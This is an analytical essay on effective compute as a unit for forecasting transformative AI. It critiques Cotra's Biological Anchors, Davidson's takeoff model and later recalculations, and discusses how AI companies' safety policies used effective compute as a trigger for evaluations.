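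Kosoy noted that this picture could justify treating the brain's own computation as an upper limit on the compute required, if researchers quickly find a good algorithm for whatever compute they have and the best algorithm's performance rises smoothly with compute. The brain reaches human performance with that much compute, so some algorithm can. But she was suspicious of the assumption that performance would rise smoothly across very different algorithms. She also pointed out that Cotra instead put most of her weight on the compute needed to train a brain-sized network with 2020 algorithms. On Xu's account, those algorithms might soon reach the end of their useful range.

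Xu then restated his view in base-year FLOP, saying that transformative AI needs some uncertain amount of 2020 FLOP and that a later year's FLOP convert into 2020 FLOP at a rate that improves fairly predictably. Kosoy asked what either claim meant if 2020 algorithms could match later ones only with a "truly astronomical" amount of compute. She suggested that Xu might be extrapolating the curve relating compute to performance. Someone would then have to say where transformative AI lies on that curve, which would require something like a chess rating for real-world performance, and Cotra's neural-network hypotheses don't use one.

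Kokotajlo said that 1e35 FLOP would probably be enough. He referred Kosoy to his thought experiment about faster computers and to Cotra's report, and asked what obstacles would make his imagined projects fail. Kosoy replied, "I didn't ask how much, I asked what does it even mean."

He then separated three questions. The first was what the unit meant, which his essay and Cotra's report explained. The second was whether 2020 algorithms could produce transformative AI without an astronomical amount of compute, and he repeated that 1e35 FLOP would probably be enough. The third was why anyone should trust the neural-network hypotheses. He mostly agreed with Kosoy on this and said the hypotheses deserved less weight than Cotra gave them.

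Kokotajlo's reply explains what $T$ means, provided that some amount of compute would be enough, because an astronomical amount is as well defined as a small one. But it doesn't address the conversion rate $M_t$. He gives no reason why the compute savings from better methods on today's tasks should predict the savings on a transformative task, or why the trend should continue when researchers switch to a very different algorithm. Kosoy's question about how to measure transformative performance also went unanswered.

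Her suggestion about extrapolated curves points to an ambiguity in $C_{2020}(p)$. A forecaster can define it as the compute that 2020 methods would actually need to reach $p$, or as the compute at which a fitted curve reaches $p$. A curve with no floor always gives a finite value, but if real 2020 methods would level off before $p$, nobody could have reached $p$ with that amount of compute.

### Cotra's 10 percent

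Cotra allowed for the possibility that 2020 methods would not work. She put the probability that the compute requirement is higher than even her evolution hypothesis implies at about 10 percent. She considered 25 percent defensible but didn't see how anyone could defend 50 percent or more. She acknowledged that she might have missed some arguments.

She gives three reasons. First, machine learning has made good progress on abilities that evolution strongly selected for, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, while using far less computation than evolution did. She estimates that our ancestors' nervous systems together performed about 3e24 FLOP every second. AlphaStar's entire training run used about 1e23 FLOP, which those nervous systems would have performed in a thirtieth of a second. If AI training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as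 capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

Researchers could also improve on natural selection in obvious ways. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals its surroundings can support, which is probably far more than an efficient search would need. Survival is a noisy test of intelligence, and an artificial environment could test for the desired behaviour more directly.

Cotra's last reason is that she doubts even experts could justify being confident that a training run as large as the evolution hypothesis allows would fail, since most of them have never considered one. Such a run could be almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anything affordable in 2020. That is enough compute to train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than the models of the time, on far more data than current trends suggest it would need.

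These are good reasons to think that evolution's total is more than enough for the kinds of ability that machines have already learned. They are weaker evidence that older methods have no limit, because a method can be very efficient at everything below its limit. The argument that nobody can be sure a run on that scale would fail also implies that nobody can be sure it would succeed. Her 10 percent therefore depends more on the lack of a strong argument for failure than on evidence of success, which may be why she accepts a figure as high as 25 percent.

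At a slightly lower level of compute, Cotra gives about 80 percent to the possibility that her long-horizon hypothesis or one needing less compute would work, though she considers a figure near one third defensible. If they failed, she thinks one possible explanation is that the estimates are too small, perhaps because the model has to be many orders of magnitude larger than a brain or needs much more experience per parameter. The other is that training itself is "fundamentally limited". A transformative model might exist among all the possible settings of the parameters, but every training technique researchers could devise within a few years would get stuck at a worse setting.

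More compute can make up for an estimate that was too low, but it may not help if the training methods themselves are limited. Cotra saw no strong reason to expect such a limit. Simple versions of gradient descent, the standard training technique, had already produced many useful behaviours, including predicting language. The most obvious missing skill in 2020 was learning new things quickly, and she thought models might have been too small for it. Her framework implied that 2020 models should be only somewhat more capable than bees and substantially less capable than mice, which didn't seem obviously wrong to her.

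The 10 percent covers both infinite requirements and finite but enormous ones. The distinction hardly matters for dates in this century. Under Cotra's limits on chip prices and spending, the largest affordable run in 2100 is roughly 2e36 FLOP. A requirement of 1e45 FLOP would still be 1e40 after the largest algorithmic improvement she allows under any hypothesis, so it could no more be met this century than an infinite one.

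### A separate term for breakthroughs

A forecast that relied only on steady progress would never reduce that 10 percent. Cotra therefore treats breakthroughs separately from incremental improvements. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints from the last part of her report, she describes breakthroughs as bringing the difficulty of training a transformative model down from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to "broadly feasible".

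Her model represents breakthroughs as a falling probability instead of a multiplier. Let $q_t$ be the probability in year $t$ that the requirement is larger than all six hypotheses predict. The chance that transformative AI is affordable in year $t$ is then

$$P_t = (1 - q_t)\sum_i w_i \Pr\!\left(\frac{T_i}{M_{i,t}} \le C_t\right),$$

where $T_i$ and $M_{i,t}$ are the requirement and multiplier for hypothesis $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight if at least one of the six works. In the spreadsheet, $q_t$ starts at 10 percent in 2025 and falls to 3 percent by 2100. As it falls, the freed probability goes to the six hypotheses in their original proportions.

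On these numbers, if none of the six would have worked in 2025, there is a 70 percent chance that a breakthrough changes this by 2100. That is about 1.6 percent a year if the chance is the same each year. The effect on the forecast is modest. Epoch AI gives Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2100 as about 78 percent. It would have been about 72 percent if $q_t$ had stayed at 10 percent.

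A separate term is the right way to handle the problem because it can move probability from an infinite compute requirement to a finite one, which no multiplier can do. The model's next step is harder to defend, because once a breakthrough arrives, it draws the new requirement from the same six hypotheses and applies all the incremental progress since 2020. If 2020 methods could never have worked, there is little reason to expect the method that does work to need the amount of compute Cotra estimated for scaled-up 2020 networks, rather than far less or far more.

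### Making the number finite by brute force

Another response is to adopt the search reading and count brute force as a 2020 method. As *Biological Anchors* explains, people with no idea how to build an intelligent machine could in principle rerun evolution until something intelligent appeared. A Go program could search every possible game. AIXI, a theoretical design, is guaranteed to do extremely well if it has infinite computation. On this view, learning how to build AI means finding ways to do something already possible with less computation, and Cotra's term for algorithmic progress includes that learning.

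AIXI's guarantee depends on infinite computation, so it doesn't make the requirement finite. Exhaustive search does, but the resulting number can be useless for forecasting. A Go board has 361 points, and each can be empty, black or white, so there are $3^{361}$, or about 1e172, arrangements. The methods of 1960 could probably play perfect Go with something like 1e172 operations, but knowing that wouldn't have helped anyone predict AlphaGo.

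Rerunning evolution seems more promising, since Cotra's estimate for it is only 1e41 FLOP. But that figure counts only the computation in animals' nervous systems, not in simulating their environment. Simulating the physical world in enough detail that intelligence would surely evolve again would take vastly more computation, and nobody knows how to set up the initial state. Researchers could instead put simplified animals with neural networks into a simplified environment. That might fit within 1e41 FLOP, but there is no guarantee that the animals would become intelligent.

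*Biological Anchors* illustrates the weakness of the reply with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist extrapolates the growth in the length of ships until they are as long as the Moon is wide, and gets 2052. When someone objects that size isn't what matters, the scientist replies that people could stand the ship on its end and climb up it. On this view, rockets are just a more efficient way to do the same thing. The conversion is valid, but the trend in ship length is still no evidence of when somebody will invent the rocket.

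A very high upper limit can still be useful. In the debate over Yudkowsky's essay, defenders of the evolution estimate argued that it restricts where the true requirement can lie. If twenty orders of magnitude separate the largest run so far from an amount that would surely be enough, each has an average probability of 5 percent. With forty, the average would be 2.5 percent. This calculation is useful to a forecaster when the upper limit is fairly low and reliable. With the limit for Go, each order of magnitude would get well under 1 percent. A critic in the same debate doubted that probability should be spread this evenly, because a method that solves a problem with a huge amount of compute doesn't generally guarantee that another can solve it with a moderate amount.

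### Treating the estimate as an upper limit

Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still found it useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he explains that he reads it as a soft upper limit on how long developers will take to build transformative AI, not as a prediction of how they will build it. By the time somebody can afford the brute-force route, somebody will probably have used either that route or a cheaper one.

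This answers much of Yudkowsky's essay. Yudkowsky often argues as if Cotra expected developers to train a brain-sized network with something like 2020 methods. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes several passages in which she says developers may do something quite different. If they find a better method, transformative AI arrives before the limit, which is consistent with the limit being correct.

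The limit still depends on the brute-force route working. If it would never work, the upper limit is infinite, which is always correct but doesn't help forecast dates. Karnofsky accepts that whether it would work is the real disagreement. He doesn't think the exact GPT architecture would produce transformative AI, but he considers something "not too far off" a strong contender. He thinks a slightly modified version of the claim Yudkowsky calls probably false is "tentative and probably true", given decades to invent new methods and training environments as well. He also saw little reason to expect a new paradigm to dominate by 2040, since deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade.

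Kosoy's version of the upper limit avoids this dependence because it relies on the brain instead of 2020 methods. The brain shows that some algorithm can produce human abilities with a certain amount of computation. But her version holds only if researchers find such an algorithm soon after they have the compute. It also depends on which computation they count. Counting a single lifetime gives an amount of compute that developers could soon afford, while counting all of evolution gives one that may stay out of reach for most of the century.

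Cotra uses her estimates as a central guess, not an upper limit. In the passages that Karnofsky quotes, she expects the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI by a date as early as 2025, because missing data or regulation could hold developers back. She also expects it to understate the chance by 2075, since researchers would probably have found a different path by then. She treats the two errors as roughly cancelling. A central guess and an upper limit need different evidence, and only the upper limit becomes completely uninformative if 2020 methods could never reach transformative performance.

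### Davidson's assumption and new paradigms

Davidson assumes that some finite amount of compute would have been enough. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) lists this premise first in its summary of his framework. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he notes that Cotra's approach allows for the possibility that "no amount would be enough".

The assumption matters little for his main question, how long AI would take to go from 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them, because that question makes sense only if AI gets that far. His probabilities are conditional on AGI, meaning AI that can do every such task, arriving by 2100. He also adjusts the model's output by hand because it leaves out certain sudden jumps, and he gives about a 6 percent chance to a jump around the human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. But anyone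 who takes a date from his model without these conditions is treating 2020 methods as certain to work.

The assumption also obscures how a new paradigm would affect the unit. In a later online exchange, Davidson mentioned the possibility of a paradigm shift that brought massive progress without much growth in effective compute. This puzzled a reader, because effective compute is by definition the amount of compute the old methods would need to match the new performance, so any gain in capability should raise it. The reader suggested that Davidson might have meant the old paradigm would need an infinite amount.

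Davidson answered that the measured size of the same progress depends on which paradigm is used to measure it. Suppose that in a new paradigm, each doubling of compute improves capabilities as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Effective compute might then grow by more than ten orders of magnitude as measured from the old paradigm, while algorithms might have improved by only a couple of orders of magnitude as measured from within the new one.

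His example is an extreme case of the problem of unequal scaling exponents. Each doubling of new-paradigm compute corresponds to a thousandfold increase in old-paradigm compute, which is about ten doublings, so old-paradigm compute grows as roughly the tenth power of new-paradigm compute. Increasing a training run from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP then adds about ten orders of magnitude in the old unit, even with no improvement in the algorithm.

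If the new paradigm can reach an error rate that the old one can't reach with any amount of compute, there is no longer even an exchange rate between old and new compute. The same improvement is infinite when measured in old-paradigm compute and modest when measured in new-paradigm compute. Researchers who already have the new paradigm can use the new measure, but a forecaster in 2020 has only the old one and no data for working out the new one.

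### Have older methods levelled off before?

Chess allows a well-documented comparison of old and new algorithms because old programs still run on new machines. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra on her report, used measurements by Hippke to compare Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with the much newer Stockfish 8. In a comment reprinted in *Biological Anchors*, he estimates that modern algorithms would have let someone win in 1995 with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Modern hardware would have made that compute far more than 1,000 times cheaper, so hardware looks several times more important than software on a logarithmic scale.

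The result reverses at the level of performance that programs reached in 2015. Christiano says software looks far more important there, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance." He means that you can't do it in practice, even though a chess program that searches possible moves would eventually play perfectly with enough compute, since the game is finite.

Another participant in the discussion guessed from the same graphs that a program's rating rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of its compute. Under that rule the rating has no ceiling, but if one gain requires squaring the compute, so does every later gain of the same size. A program that goes from 1e10 operations to 1e20 for the first gain needs 1e40 for the next and 1e80 for the one after. A forecaster who found such a curve could calculate a finite compute requirement, but it would be too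 large to be of practical use.

Charlie Steiner added that modern Stockfish beats historical programs even on the same resources, except on computers too old to have enough memory to load it. So a better method may not run at all on older hardware. This fits Xu's idea that many new algorithms exist to make use of larger machines. It also means that comparisons at the oldest compute budgets could not have revealed the value of those algorithms.

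The LSTM is a more relevant case for language models, and the evidence that it has a higher loss floor than the transformer is weak. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside review of Davidson's report, summarises the scaling curves that Droppo and Elibol fitted to speech models in 2021. In those curves, LSTMs and transformers had the same floor, a loss of 0.307, and differed only in how quickly they approached it. The MIT experiments on text likewise used one floor of 1.9 for both families. On this evidence, an LSTM could eventually match any transformer, but the compute it needed would grow rapidly as transformers improved.

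It is hard to establish that LSTMs and transformers have the same loss floor. A model far above its floor gives little information about where the floor lies, and nobody has trained LSTMs of the original kind at anything like the scale of a frontier transformer. The same small experiments could also fit a slightly higher floor for LSTMs, in which case no amount of compute would let LSTMs match the best current models.

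These cases show that older methods often become impractical well before newer ones stop improving. They don't show that any method has an absolute limit if it can learn and still has room to grow. But a practical limit is usually enough to cause trouble for a forecast, because a requirement of 1e80 FLOP is no more useful than an infinite one.

### Is reasoning training a 2020 method?

Reasoning models are the best candidate for a paradigm change since Cotra's 2020 report. If ordinary language models would have levelled off below them, no amount of compute would have let 2020 algorithms match what AI can do now, and a forecaster who assumed those algorithms should have expected an infinite FLOP requirement.

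The reviewer of Davidson's report thought that even chain-of-thought prompting was a qualitative change. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* compares it to moving from quick intuition to deliberate thought, and argues that efficiency measures like Hernandez and Brown's can't capture it. Those measures hold the task fixed, but a model that writes out its steps produces a different kind of text, so it is in effect doing a different task. The reviewer wouldn't have been shocked if a few more such tricks had led to AGI within a few years.

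Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective disagrees about the importance of the change. It notes that the length of tasks AI can complete began to grow faster around 2024, when developers started letting models use much more compute while answering, but it doesn't consider this the kind of insight Yudkowsky predicted. It says the scaling trends have mostly held, and the shift was probably too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude.

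The available measurements support Astral Codex Ten's view. Ho and Berg's ninefold estimate for o1 on science questions is finite and required only a modest extrapolation, and *Select and Improve* found no new reasoning patterns after reinforcement learning. Neither result suggests that the newer method got past a limit that older methods could not. The knowledge reading gives even less reason to call the newer method a new paradigm, because Cotra had described most of the idea in 2020 and developers still train large neural networks by gradient descent.

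But older models can match newer ones most easily on short questions. A plain model that has a small chance of error at each step, and never learns to detect its mistakes, could do well on questions that need two steps and still fail almost every task that needs a thousand. More training compute would reduce the errors, but if it couldn't reduce them enough, the compute the plain model needed for long tasks would be enormous or infinite. The ninefold figure doesn't rule this out.

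It also leaves it partly unclear whether Yudkowsky's prediction was wrong. AI built with transformers and gradient descent has gone well beyond the level he expected scaled-up GPT models to reach, so he was wrong if his prediction covers later versions of those methods. But he specified the exact architecture and the training techniques of the time, and developers have since changed both. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, argues that his criticism of Cotra's methodology still stands, because estimating the compute requirement was always the hard part and she got it seriously wrong.

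A developer could test the literal version by training plain 2020-style models at several increasing budgets and giving them tasks that take a person a day. If their scores kept rising steadily, reasoning training would have a finite multiplier on those tasks. If the scores flattened, 2020 recipes would probably have a limit that matters. The largest run would need at least as much compute as training one of today's frontier models, and it would produce a model the developer knew in advance would be obsolete.

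## Do these ambiguities change the forecast date?

Some of these ambiguities change the forecast date by months, and others by a decade or more. The requirement and the multiplier affect the date only through their ratio, which under certain conditions does not depend on the base year.

### When the base year cancels

Let $C_b(p)$ be the least compute with which the methods of year $b$ reach performance $p$, and let $p^*$ be transformative performance. The requirement $T$ is $C_b(p^*)$. The multiplier at the same performance is $C_b(p^*)/C_t(p^*)$, so

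$$\frac{T}{M_t} = \frac{C_b(p^*)}{C_b(p^*)/C_t(p^*)} = C_t(p^*).$$

Forecasters would get the same date whether they chose 2020, 2012 or 1960 as the base year. The date would also be the same whether they froze the recipes of 2020 or only the knowledge of 2020, as long as they used the same interpretation for both quantities. This fails if $C_b(p^*)$ is infinite, because the ratio is then undefined.

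In practice forecasters measure the multiplier at some other performance $q$, such as a score on an image benchmark, and their calculation becomes

$$\frac{C_b(p^*)}{M_t(q)} = C_t(p^*) \times \frac{M_t(p^*)}{M_t(q)}.$$

The fraction on the right is the error. It equals 1 in the base year and drifts away from 1 if methods improve at different rates on the two tasks, so an earlier base year tends to produce a larger error.

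Suppose that methods improve threefold a year on benchmarks but only 1.5-fold a year at transformative performance, and that the requirement is 1e35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. A forecaster who converts this to FLOP with 2026 algorithms at the benchmark rate gets 1.4e32. The correct figure is 8.8e33, so the forecaster's estimate is 64 times too small.

### How many years is an order of magnitude worth?

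A simple calculation shows how such factors affect dates. Start with GPT-3's 1e23 FLOP in 2020 and take a requirement of 1e35, close to Cotra's median. The gap is 12 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a constant factor $G$ each year, closing the gap takes

$$\text{years} = \frac{12}{\log_{10} G}.$$

This gives about 22 years, or 2042, if growth is 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years, or 2032, if it is 10.7-fold. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected the lower rate, and Epoch AI's data imply the higher one.

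Each order of magnitude shifts the forecast date by about 1.8 years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster rate. The table applies these rates to some of the ambiguities from earlier sections. The double-counting rows show the effect of counting an improvement in both the requirement and the multiplier.

| Ambiguity | Factor | Shift at 3.6-fold growth | Shift at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
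| 2020 or 2022 as the base year, if efficiency doubles yearly | 4 | 1.1 years | 7 months |
| Double-counting the experts' 2–5 years of discoveries | up to 32 | up to 2.7 years | up to 1.5 years |
| Double-counting Chinchilla scaling, at 1e25 FLOP | 46 | 3.0 years | 1.6 years |
| Double-counting tactics that shorten the training horizon | up to 3,000 | up to 6.3 years | up to 3.4 years |
| Cotra's short-horizon or long-horizon median | 10 million | 12.6 years | 6.8 years |

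Confusion about the base year hardly affects the forecast date. The choice between Cotra's hypotheses affects it a lot when growth is slow and less when it is fast. Astral Codex Ten plays down even that choice because her highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel, so keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. This is true of the average, but it gives no reason to think that the centre of her estimates is correct. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes her model as very sensitive to the distribution of requirements.

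### A slower rate at transformative performance

An error in the growth rate is harder to limit than an error in the requirement, because it compounds every year. To isolate the effect of the reference performance, we can hold physical compute growth at 3.6-fold a year and keep everything else in the sketch fixed. If methods improve threefold a year at transformative performance, as they do on benchmarks, effective compute grows about 10.8-fold a year and the gap closes in 12 years, in 2032. If methods improve only 1.5-fold a year at transformative performance, effective compute grows 5.4-fold a year and the gap closes in about 16 years, in 2036.

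The figure 3.6 here is the growth of physical compute alone. In the earlier calculation, 3.6 was the growth Cotra and Davidson supposedly expected in effective compute, which also includes better methods. The two numbers match by coincidence.

Four years probably understates the difference, because physical compute can't keep growing 3.6-fold a year for long. John Crox, who reviewed Davidson's model in 2025, estimated that spending could keep growing at its current pace until around 2030. After that, a leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the datacentres for its next model. Suppose budgets stop growing in 2030 and physical compute then rises only 1.5-fold a year, roughly the rate at which chips are getting cheaper. If methods improve threefold a year, developers have 1.7 orders of magnitude left to cover in 2030 and finish by about 2033. If methods improve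 1.5-fold a year, they have 4.7 left and finish in about 2043. The same disagreement about reference performance now changes the date by a decade, because at the slower rate developers have more left to cover after budgets stop growing.

The forecast date could also be too late. Hernandez and Brown suspected that efficiency improves fastest before anyone has reached the ability in question. If efficiency at transformative performance improved tenfold a year, the original gap would close in under eight years.

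### Cotra's forecast after six years

With Cotra's best-guess inputs, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts the probability that developers can afford transformative AI at about 8 percent by 2030 and 46 percent by 2050. Davidson's 2023 model brought the median forward to 2043. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains that this is partly because he included the work AI does before it can do everything, some of which speeds up AI research. Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040 in 2022.

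Even these dates now look late, according to Astral Codex Ten, which says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. It finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute. They left out the growing length of training runs, but their big mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, when Epoch AI's figure is 200 percent. Cotra based her rate mainly on the AlexNet study and then lowered it.

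The 3.6-fold growth attributed to Cotra is hard to reconcile with her own long-run inputs. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, spending on the largest run to double every two years from 2025 to 2040, and the compute requirement to halve every 2 to 3.5 years. Together, these rates make effective compute grow 2.3- to 2.6-fold a year. The sketch then gives a date between 2048 and 2054, which fits her published median far better than 2042 does. The 3.6-fold figure may include the years before 2025, since she assumed that spending on a single run would reach $1 billion by then. Crox puts growth at about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's original model and about 12-fold in Epoch's data, so the forecasts may have missed by more than the comparison of 3.6 with 10.7 suggests.

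Astral Codex Ten says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. The sketch supports this claim, giving 2036 when her long-run growth in physical compute (about 1.9-fold a year) is combined with a threefold annual improvement in methods. But Cotra also limited how far methods could improve. Under her medium-horizon hypothesis, which she weighted most heavily, the limit was three orders of magnitude by 2100, and methods that improve threefold a year reach it in just over six years. Physical compute has to supply the other nine orders of magnitude, which takes 33 years at her growth rate, whether methods reach their limit in six years or twenty.

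Treating the limit as a sudden stop exaggerates its effect, since Cotra had progress slow down gradually. Still, a forecaster who corrected the rate and left the limit alone would have gained much less than the simple sketch implies. The tournament forecasts show something similar. The superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave answers that imply the compute requirement halves every 1.6 years, faster than in any of Cotra's forecasts. Their answers aren't strictly comparable with hers because they were asked about image recognition. But when the tournament's organisers put those answers into her model, the median moved later, to about 2090, because the superforecasters also expected much slower growth in spending and slower falls in the price of compute. Lengthening their halving time to allow for the harder task did not significantly change the result.

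### Two corrections behind the date 2030

The retrospective's most striking evidence is that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers. Crox's review shows that two changes produced that date.

Crox first adjusted the growth rates. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy uses a "semi-endogenous" growth model, in which the rate of progress depends on how quickly research inputs, including researchers, increase. Each doubling of research inputs gives 1.25 doublings of software quality, so Crox couldn't directly enter a threefold improvement a year. He raised the growth of research inputs to 2.4-fold a year, since $2.4^{1.25}$ is about 3, and he also raised the growth of spending on training.

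He then lowered the requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, weighted by economic value. His evidence included a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on which the best models scored about as well as human researchers given roughly four hours. Crox conceded that the percentage was hard to ground empirically and considered anything from 1 to 10 percent plausible. He put the effective compute of those systems at about 1e27 FLOP, partly by guessing the size of unpublished models from their prices. He then extrapolated to full automation using Davidson's curve, which puts six orders of magnitude between automating 1 percent of tasks and automating all of them.

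| Version of Davidson's model | Requirement (2022 FLOP) | AI can do all economic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original best guess | 1e36 | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | 1e36 | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2e32 | 2032 |
| Both changes | 2e32 | late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of 2030 is the mean of a wider set of scenarios, in some of which growth slows. Astral Codex Ten presents it as the result of recalculating with Epoch's numbers and doesn't mention the lower requirement. But Epoch's growth rates alone moved the date by only about five or six years. To get from there to 2028, Crox also had to make the requirement 5,000 times smaller.

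The choice of base year has almost no effect on the date implied by Crox's new requirement. Suppose methods had improved ten times more between 2022 and 2024 than he assumed. The systems of 2024 would then have an effective compute of 1e28 FLOP instead of 1e27, and the requirement would rise from 2e32 to 2e33. The gap would still be 5.3 orders of magnitude, so the date would stay the same. Although Crox states the requirement in 2022 FLOP, he is really estimating how far the systems of 2024 were from full automation.

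This shorter distance also makes the reference performance less important. At 10.7-fold annual growth, 5.3 orders of magnitude take about five years, and at 5.4-fold they take about seven. In his conservative scenario, Crox assumes methods improve only 1.5-fold a year, because critics think the usual measurements don't separate doing old tasks with less compute from making new, larger models better. With that rate, slower hardware growth and a requirement of 1e35 FLOP, he got a date in the mid-2030s.

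### Does the better date vindicate the unit?

Astral Codex Ten thinks the record supports Cotra's way of counting. Since 2020, AI has improved mostly through huge datacentres, and better methods have acted as a multiplier on compute rather than as "some totally different incommensurable paradigm". Her forecast faced a real risk that progress would stall while compute kept growing, or would come from an invention that had little to do with compute, but neither happened.

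But the agreement with 2030 comes only from other forecasts, since transformative AI hasn't arrived and nobody can yet compare the date with an outcome. Many of today's forecasters also rely on the same trends in compute and methods that Crox used in the model.

Even if a transformative model arrived in 2030, that wouldn't establish how much compute it would have required with 2020 algorithms. Suppose physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 1e23 FLOP in 2020. The model's developer will have used about 4e28 physical FLOP. The requirement in 2020 FLOP is that number times the multiplier the forecaster assumes for algorithmic progress since 2020.

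| Assumed improvement in methods per year | Implied multiplier, 2020–2030 | Implied requirement (2020 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 14 | 5e29 |
| 1.5-fold | 58 | 2e30 |
| 3-fold | 59,000 | 2e33 |
| 10-fold | 10 billion | 4e38 |

Every row fits the arrival date exactly, but the implied requirements differ by almost nine orders of magnitude, and the row a forecaster picks depends on which benchmark supplied the rate. It's also possible that 2020 methods would never have reached the forecast capability, in which case none of the rows is right. A corrected growth rate can therefore describe the past and give a good date even if the figure of 1e35 FLOP "with 2020 algorithms" doesn't describe anything that could have happened.

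### What would tell the explanations apart?

Physical compute, methods and AI's abilities have all grown together since 2020, so we can't tell from their trends whether growth in one caused growth in another or merely coincided with it. A slowdown in compute growth would help us tell. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from METR's finding that AI agents' time horizon, the length of software tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It says growing compute arguably drove this trend, and models the effect of slower growth. In its model, the time horizon depends on compute and algorithms, and algorithmic progress itself depends on the compute available for experiments. The model leaves out the possibility that AI improves its own software ever faster without more compute.

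Suppose physical compute now grows roughly 3.6-fold a year and methods improve roughly threefold, and then the growth of physical compute drops to 1.5-fold. If abilities depend on effective compute and methods keep improving at the same pace, the doubling time should lengthen from seven months to about eleven. If methods slow down in proportion, because researchers have less compute for experiments, it should lengthen to about 22 months. A doubling time that stayed at seven months would count against effective compute as an explanation, unless methods had sped up enough to compensate.

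A slowdown would test whether effective compute drives progress today, but it would reveal little about 2020 methods. Testing those would require scaling up 2020-style models. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, six years of progress are worth a factor of 729, so a model trained with 2020 methods on 7e26 FLOP should match one trained with 2026 methods on 1e24 FLOP.

The important comparison would be on tasks that were not used to estimate the factor of 729, especially long ones. If the models matched on those too, and the factor held for pairs of different sizes, forecasters would have good reason to use 2020 FLOP to convert algorithmic progress into compute, at least up to the level those models reached. If the models matched only on the benchmarks, the threefold rate would be wrong for converting a requirement for transformative AI.

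## What could repair or replace the unit?

Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, thinks that most people who use effective compute would do better to talk about benchmark scores. He objects that a model's effective compute depends on the benchmark and on the size of the training run. People who use the unit rarely specify either, or even the year of the methods they are comparing. He also expects the unit to get harder to define as AI moves away from plain language models. If a new system reasons better than its predecessor but recalls fewer facts, its effective compute is higher when measured by one test and lower when measured by another.

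Some developers run thorough safety evaluations whenever effective compute has doubled. Larsen proposes running them instead after every 5 percent gain on a simple benchmark, such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Simple benchmarks cost little to run and still work when model designs change.

One worry about test scores is that developers can game them more easily than operation counts. Larsen replies that developers can game effective compute in the same way, because they calculate it from a benchmark. A developer could let its model do badly on the test and then claim that effective compute hadn't risen, even if the model was clearly better overall. This reply is a good defence of scores against effective compute, but not against physical compute, which a model can't reduce by answering badly.

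### Effective compute in company safety policies

Larsen worried about the voluntary safety policies of AI companies, which used effective compute to decide when a model needed new tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute a model would have taken to train without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques, and tracked it through measures such as loss on a test set. Larsen points out that this definition includes a metric but not the baseline techniques or the scale. It also lacks a way to count later improvements that make a model far more useful without lowering its loss. OpenAI promised evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough, but didn't define effective compute.

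These gaps could determine whether a company ran its tests. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than the scaling curve recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Suppose a developer's last run split its compute optimally, and the next uses six times as much compute but has a quarter of the optimal number of parameters and four times the optimal amount of text. If the methods are otherwise unchanged, multiplying physical compute by an algorithmic factor gives a sixfold increase. But on the curve from Hoffmann and colleagues, an optimally split run would need only about 3.3 times the last run's compute to match the new run's loss.

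Anthropic's trigger was a fourfold increase, which lies between the two. When the company released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it said the model was more capable than its earlier Opus model but hadn't reached the fourfold threshold. Outsiders who discussed the announcement couldn't agree on which calculation Anthropic had used.

Anthropic also had trouble using the unit to make predictions. Its first policy included a safety buffer of sixfold scaling. In a review published with the October 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that its evaluations in one domain weren't designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

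Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect that July, sets its thresholds by what AI systems can do, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. A model can cross the threshold for automated AI research by replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or by plausibly helping to double the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities".

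A footnote illustrates the doubling with the old method of multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency. If each grows threefold in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring something like 81-fold. If physical compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in that year, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress rather than two. But the footnote is only an illustration, and Anthropic needs some measure of aggregate capability to apply the threshold.

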